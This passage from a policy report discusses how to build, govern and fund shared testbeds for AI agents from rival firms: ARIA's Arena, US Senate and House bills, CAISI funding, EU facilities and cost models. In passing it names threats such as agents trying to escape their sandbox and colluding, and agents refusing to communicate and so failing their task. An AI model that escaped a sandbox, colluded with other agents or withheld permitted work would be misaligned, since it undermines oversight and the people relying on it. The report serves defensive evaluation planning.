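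ARIA's plan gives each agent a task and security rules, such as not revealing certain data. Each agent is scored separately on completing the task and keeping the rules. This would show when an agent keeps the rules but fails its task because it refuses to communicate. ARIA also intends to measure the cost of completing a task and how well an agent performs across different challenges.

ARIA tentatively plans to award £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. It can add or retire challenges every quarter, which limits how long a team can benefit from training on one of them. Changing the challenges also hurts reproducibility, because scores from different quarters become hard to compare. ARIA plans to enter its own baseline agent. If it left that agent unchanged, changes in the agent's score would show how much harder or easier the Arena had become.

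ARIA expects a test facility shared by rival teams to face several threats, including agents that try to break out of their sandbox, people who enter under many false identities to distort the rankings, theft of other teams' strategies, and attempts to overload the system. It does not intend to host the agents itself. This keeps each team's code off the shared servers but makes it hard for the organisers to check what is at the other end of a connection. For example, a team could secretly have a person help its agent. For commercial tests, where a stolen instruction could reveal a firm's lowest price, hosting the agents in separate sealed sandboxes might be worth the extra risk to the host.

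ARIA will choose the challenges and control governance, while its partners, Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, build and run the Arena. A safety committee will give independent opinions on matters such as rule changes and the disclosure of weaknesses. ARIA has said it is open to sharing legal liability with its partners for attacks by participants, but has not promised to. It now expects to open the Arena in early 2027, after first planning for the third quarter of 2026. Taking part is voluntary, and a high score will not give an agent legal approval.

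### Bills in the US Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which four senators from both parties introduced in February. The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy to set up a testbed programme within a year of enactment. Government laboratories and companies of all sizes would use it to test AI systems. Its definition of a testbed covers facilities "virtual or otherwise", so a digital twin would qualify.

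The testbed sections of the bill, 102 to 105, provide no money. If NIST used the Department of Energy's computers or laboratories, it would normally have to reimburse the department, although the bill allows a waiver. The agencies would have to report on these payments within a year of enactment, evaluate the programme within three years of its start, and close it seven years after enactment.

The bill would also create a voluntary programme for companies that make foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on), or agents and robots based on them. It gives NIST's AI centre no new enforcement powers and restricts access to material that companies declare confidential. The agencies would have to prioritise security weaknesses, including threats from weapons and the ability to mount cyberattacks. The four testbed sections don't require a test in which agents from different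 firms interact. The agencies could choose to run one, but they could also satisfy the bill by testing each vendor's model separately.

The Senate has not passed the bill. In August 2026 Modern Action listed it as in committee, with an order for a corrected reprint as the latest step. An earlier version cleared the committee by voice vote in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, so committee approval would not guarantee that the bill becomes law.

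Public testing could give false comfort, especially if companies advertise that their agents have passed. A joint test covers only one combination of agents. If ten firms each update their agents four times a year, the combination changes about every nine days, so a certificate would probably be out of date within two weeks. Even if the combination stayed the same, its failure rate could still be 1% after 300 runs without a failure. Instead of a simple pass, a cautious host would publish the date, the versions of the agents, the disturbances it tried and the range of failure rates that the results allow. It could also test each agent with many different partners, so that the result depends less on one combination.

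Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a stronger proposal from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a sponsor of the voluntary bill. She wants NIST to set standards for the most advanced models, the government and outside groups to test these models continuously, and independent auditors to check compliance. Continuous testing would reduce the problem of expired results. But Cantwell's October 2026 framework contains no legislative text, and her staff have not settled how the government would enforce it.

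### Whether governments have the staff and access

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would do much of this work, is small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to vote for the money, because an authorisation only sets a limit on spending.

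Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, called $20 million insufficient. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Earlier that month, he and the Democrat Lori Trahan had requested comments on a discussion draft, not yet a bill, that included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft also includes a testbed programme and would stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models.

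The cyber range at Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can acquire the skill and win a developer's cooperation. But a joint test between firms needs a different kind of access. Although the ten shops' agents may run on models that anyone can rent, only the shops can provide the instructions, spending limits and trading records that the host needs.

In a June 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon proposes a consortium led by DARPA (the US defence research agency) and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute models and computing, and in return receive help from government-funded researchers, early access to results and a share of the rights to inventions. He separately proposes a research fellowship, including small grants, at about $40 million a year. Agencies could start on a smaller scale by redirecting 5% to 10% of their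 existing AI research money. The consortium appears to remain a proposal.

Researchers outside large companies also need access. The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource pilot permanent, giving universities computing power, data, models and AI testbeds. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that senators reintroduced the bill in 2026. The House committee that approved the CAISI bill also voted 29–0 for a measure to put the resource into law, but neither chamber appears to have passed its measure.

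### Money for twins is not money for interacting agents

Governments already pay for digital twins, mostly to model physical systems. The European Union's Destination Earth, for example, builds twins of the planet to study extreme weather and adaptation to climate change. This funding doesn't cover the other things a multi-agent test needs, such as agents that belong to different owners, rules for how they negotiate and a way to score the group.

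The EU's testing and experimentation facilities are closer to a shared environment. Since 2023 the EU and its member states have paid for sites where companies can try AI and robots in realistic conditions. The sites cover manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities, with a budget of about €220 million. Companies use them voluntarily, mainly to test their own products. A site that imitates a factory could host several suppliers' agents, but that would go beyond its main purpose.

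Adding agents to an existing twin may be the cheapest way to get a shared environment. For example, letting two organisations' agents control neighbouring sectors in the London airspace twin would require an agreement between them, a neutral host and new scores, but no new flight records or aircraft models. Fewer twins exist for markets and offices, so a larger share of the money would have to go on building the simulated environment.

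### Access, control and cost

Running an environment can cost more than building it. Suppose each agent uses €5 of computing in a run. A test with ten agents and 300 runs then costs €15,000. Running 20 such tests every month, to keep up with new versions of the agents, costs €3.6 million a year before staff. If the ten shops split this equally, each would pay €360,000, which a large bank could afford but a hardware shop could not.

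| Model | Who can use it | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition, such as the Arena | Teams from anywhere | A public agency | Taxpayers | Contestants may not behave like trading firms |
| Research grants, such as the $10 million call | Universities and non-profits, with companies as partners | Researchers, within the funders' priorities | Philanthropy, Google and a public agency | The money ends after one or two years |
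| National testbeds, as in the Senate bill | Companies and laboratories that volunteer | Government agencies | Taxpayers, with payments between agencies | Firms with risky agents can stay away |
| A research body for insurers | Probably insurers and their customers | Insurers | Policyholders, through their premiums | Little reason to study losses that insurers exclude |
| A marketplace operator | Firms that trade there | The operator | Members, through fees | Little reason to look for collusion that raises its income |
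| A vendor's product | Paying customers | Each customer | Customers | Other firms' agents are usually imitations |
| A laboratory's own simulator | The laboratory's staff | The laboratory | The laboratory | It marks its own models |

Firms that already share a marketplace should pay for its joint tests through their fees, because they receive most of the benefit and the operator can require them to take part. Charging each firm by its trade volume would keep small shops in the tests. A public subsidy for these tests would mostly replace money that the firms have good reason to spend themselves.

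The case for public funding is stronger where no operator exists, and where the firms profit from the failure. Public money could also pay for comparisons between test results and real trading, provided the host publishes them. A single firm has little reason to fund a comparison that would also benefit its rivals, but without one nobody can judge whether to trust the environment. An independent board should choose the tests, since a company that controls them can favour situations its own agents handle well.

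A government can also create demand for joint testing without building a facility. If it buys supplies through agents, it can require bidders to enter their own agents in a joint test before they compete for a contract. The bidders would then pay for their part of the test, and the government would see how their agents behave before trading with them.
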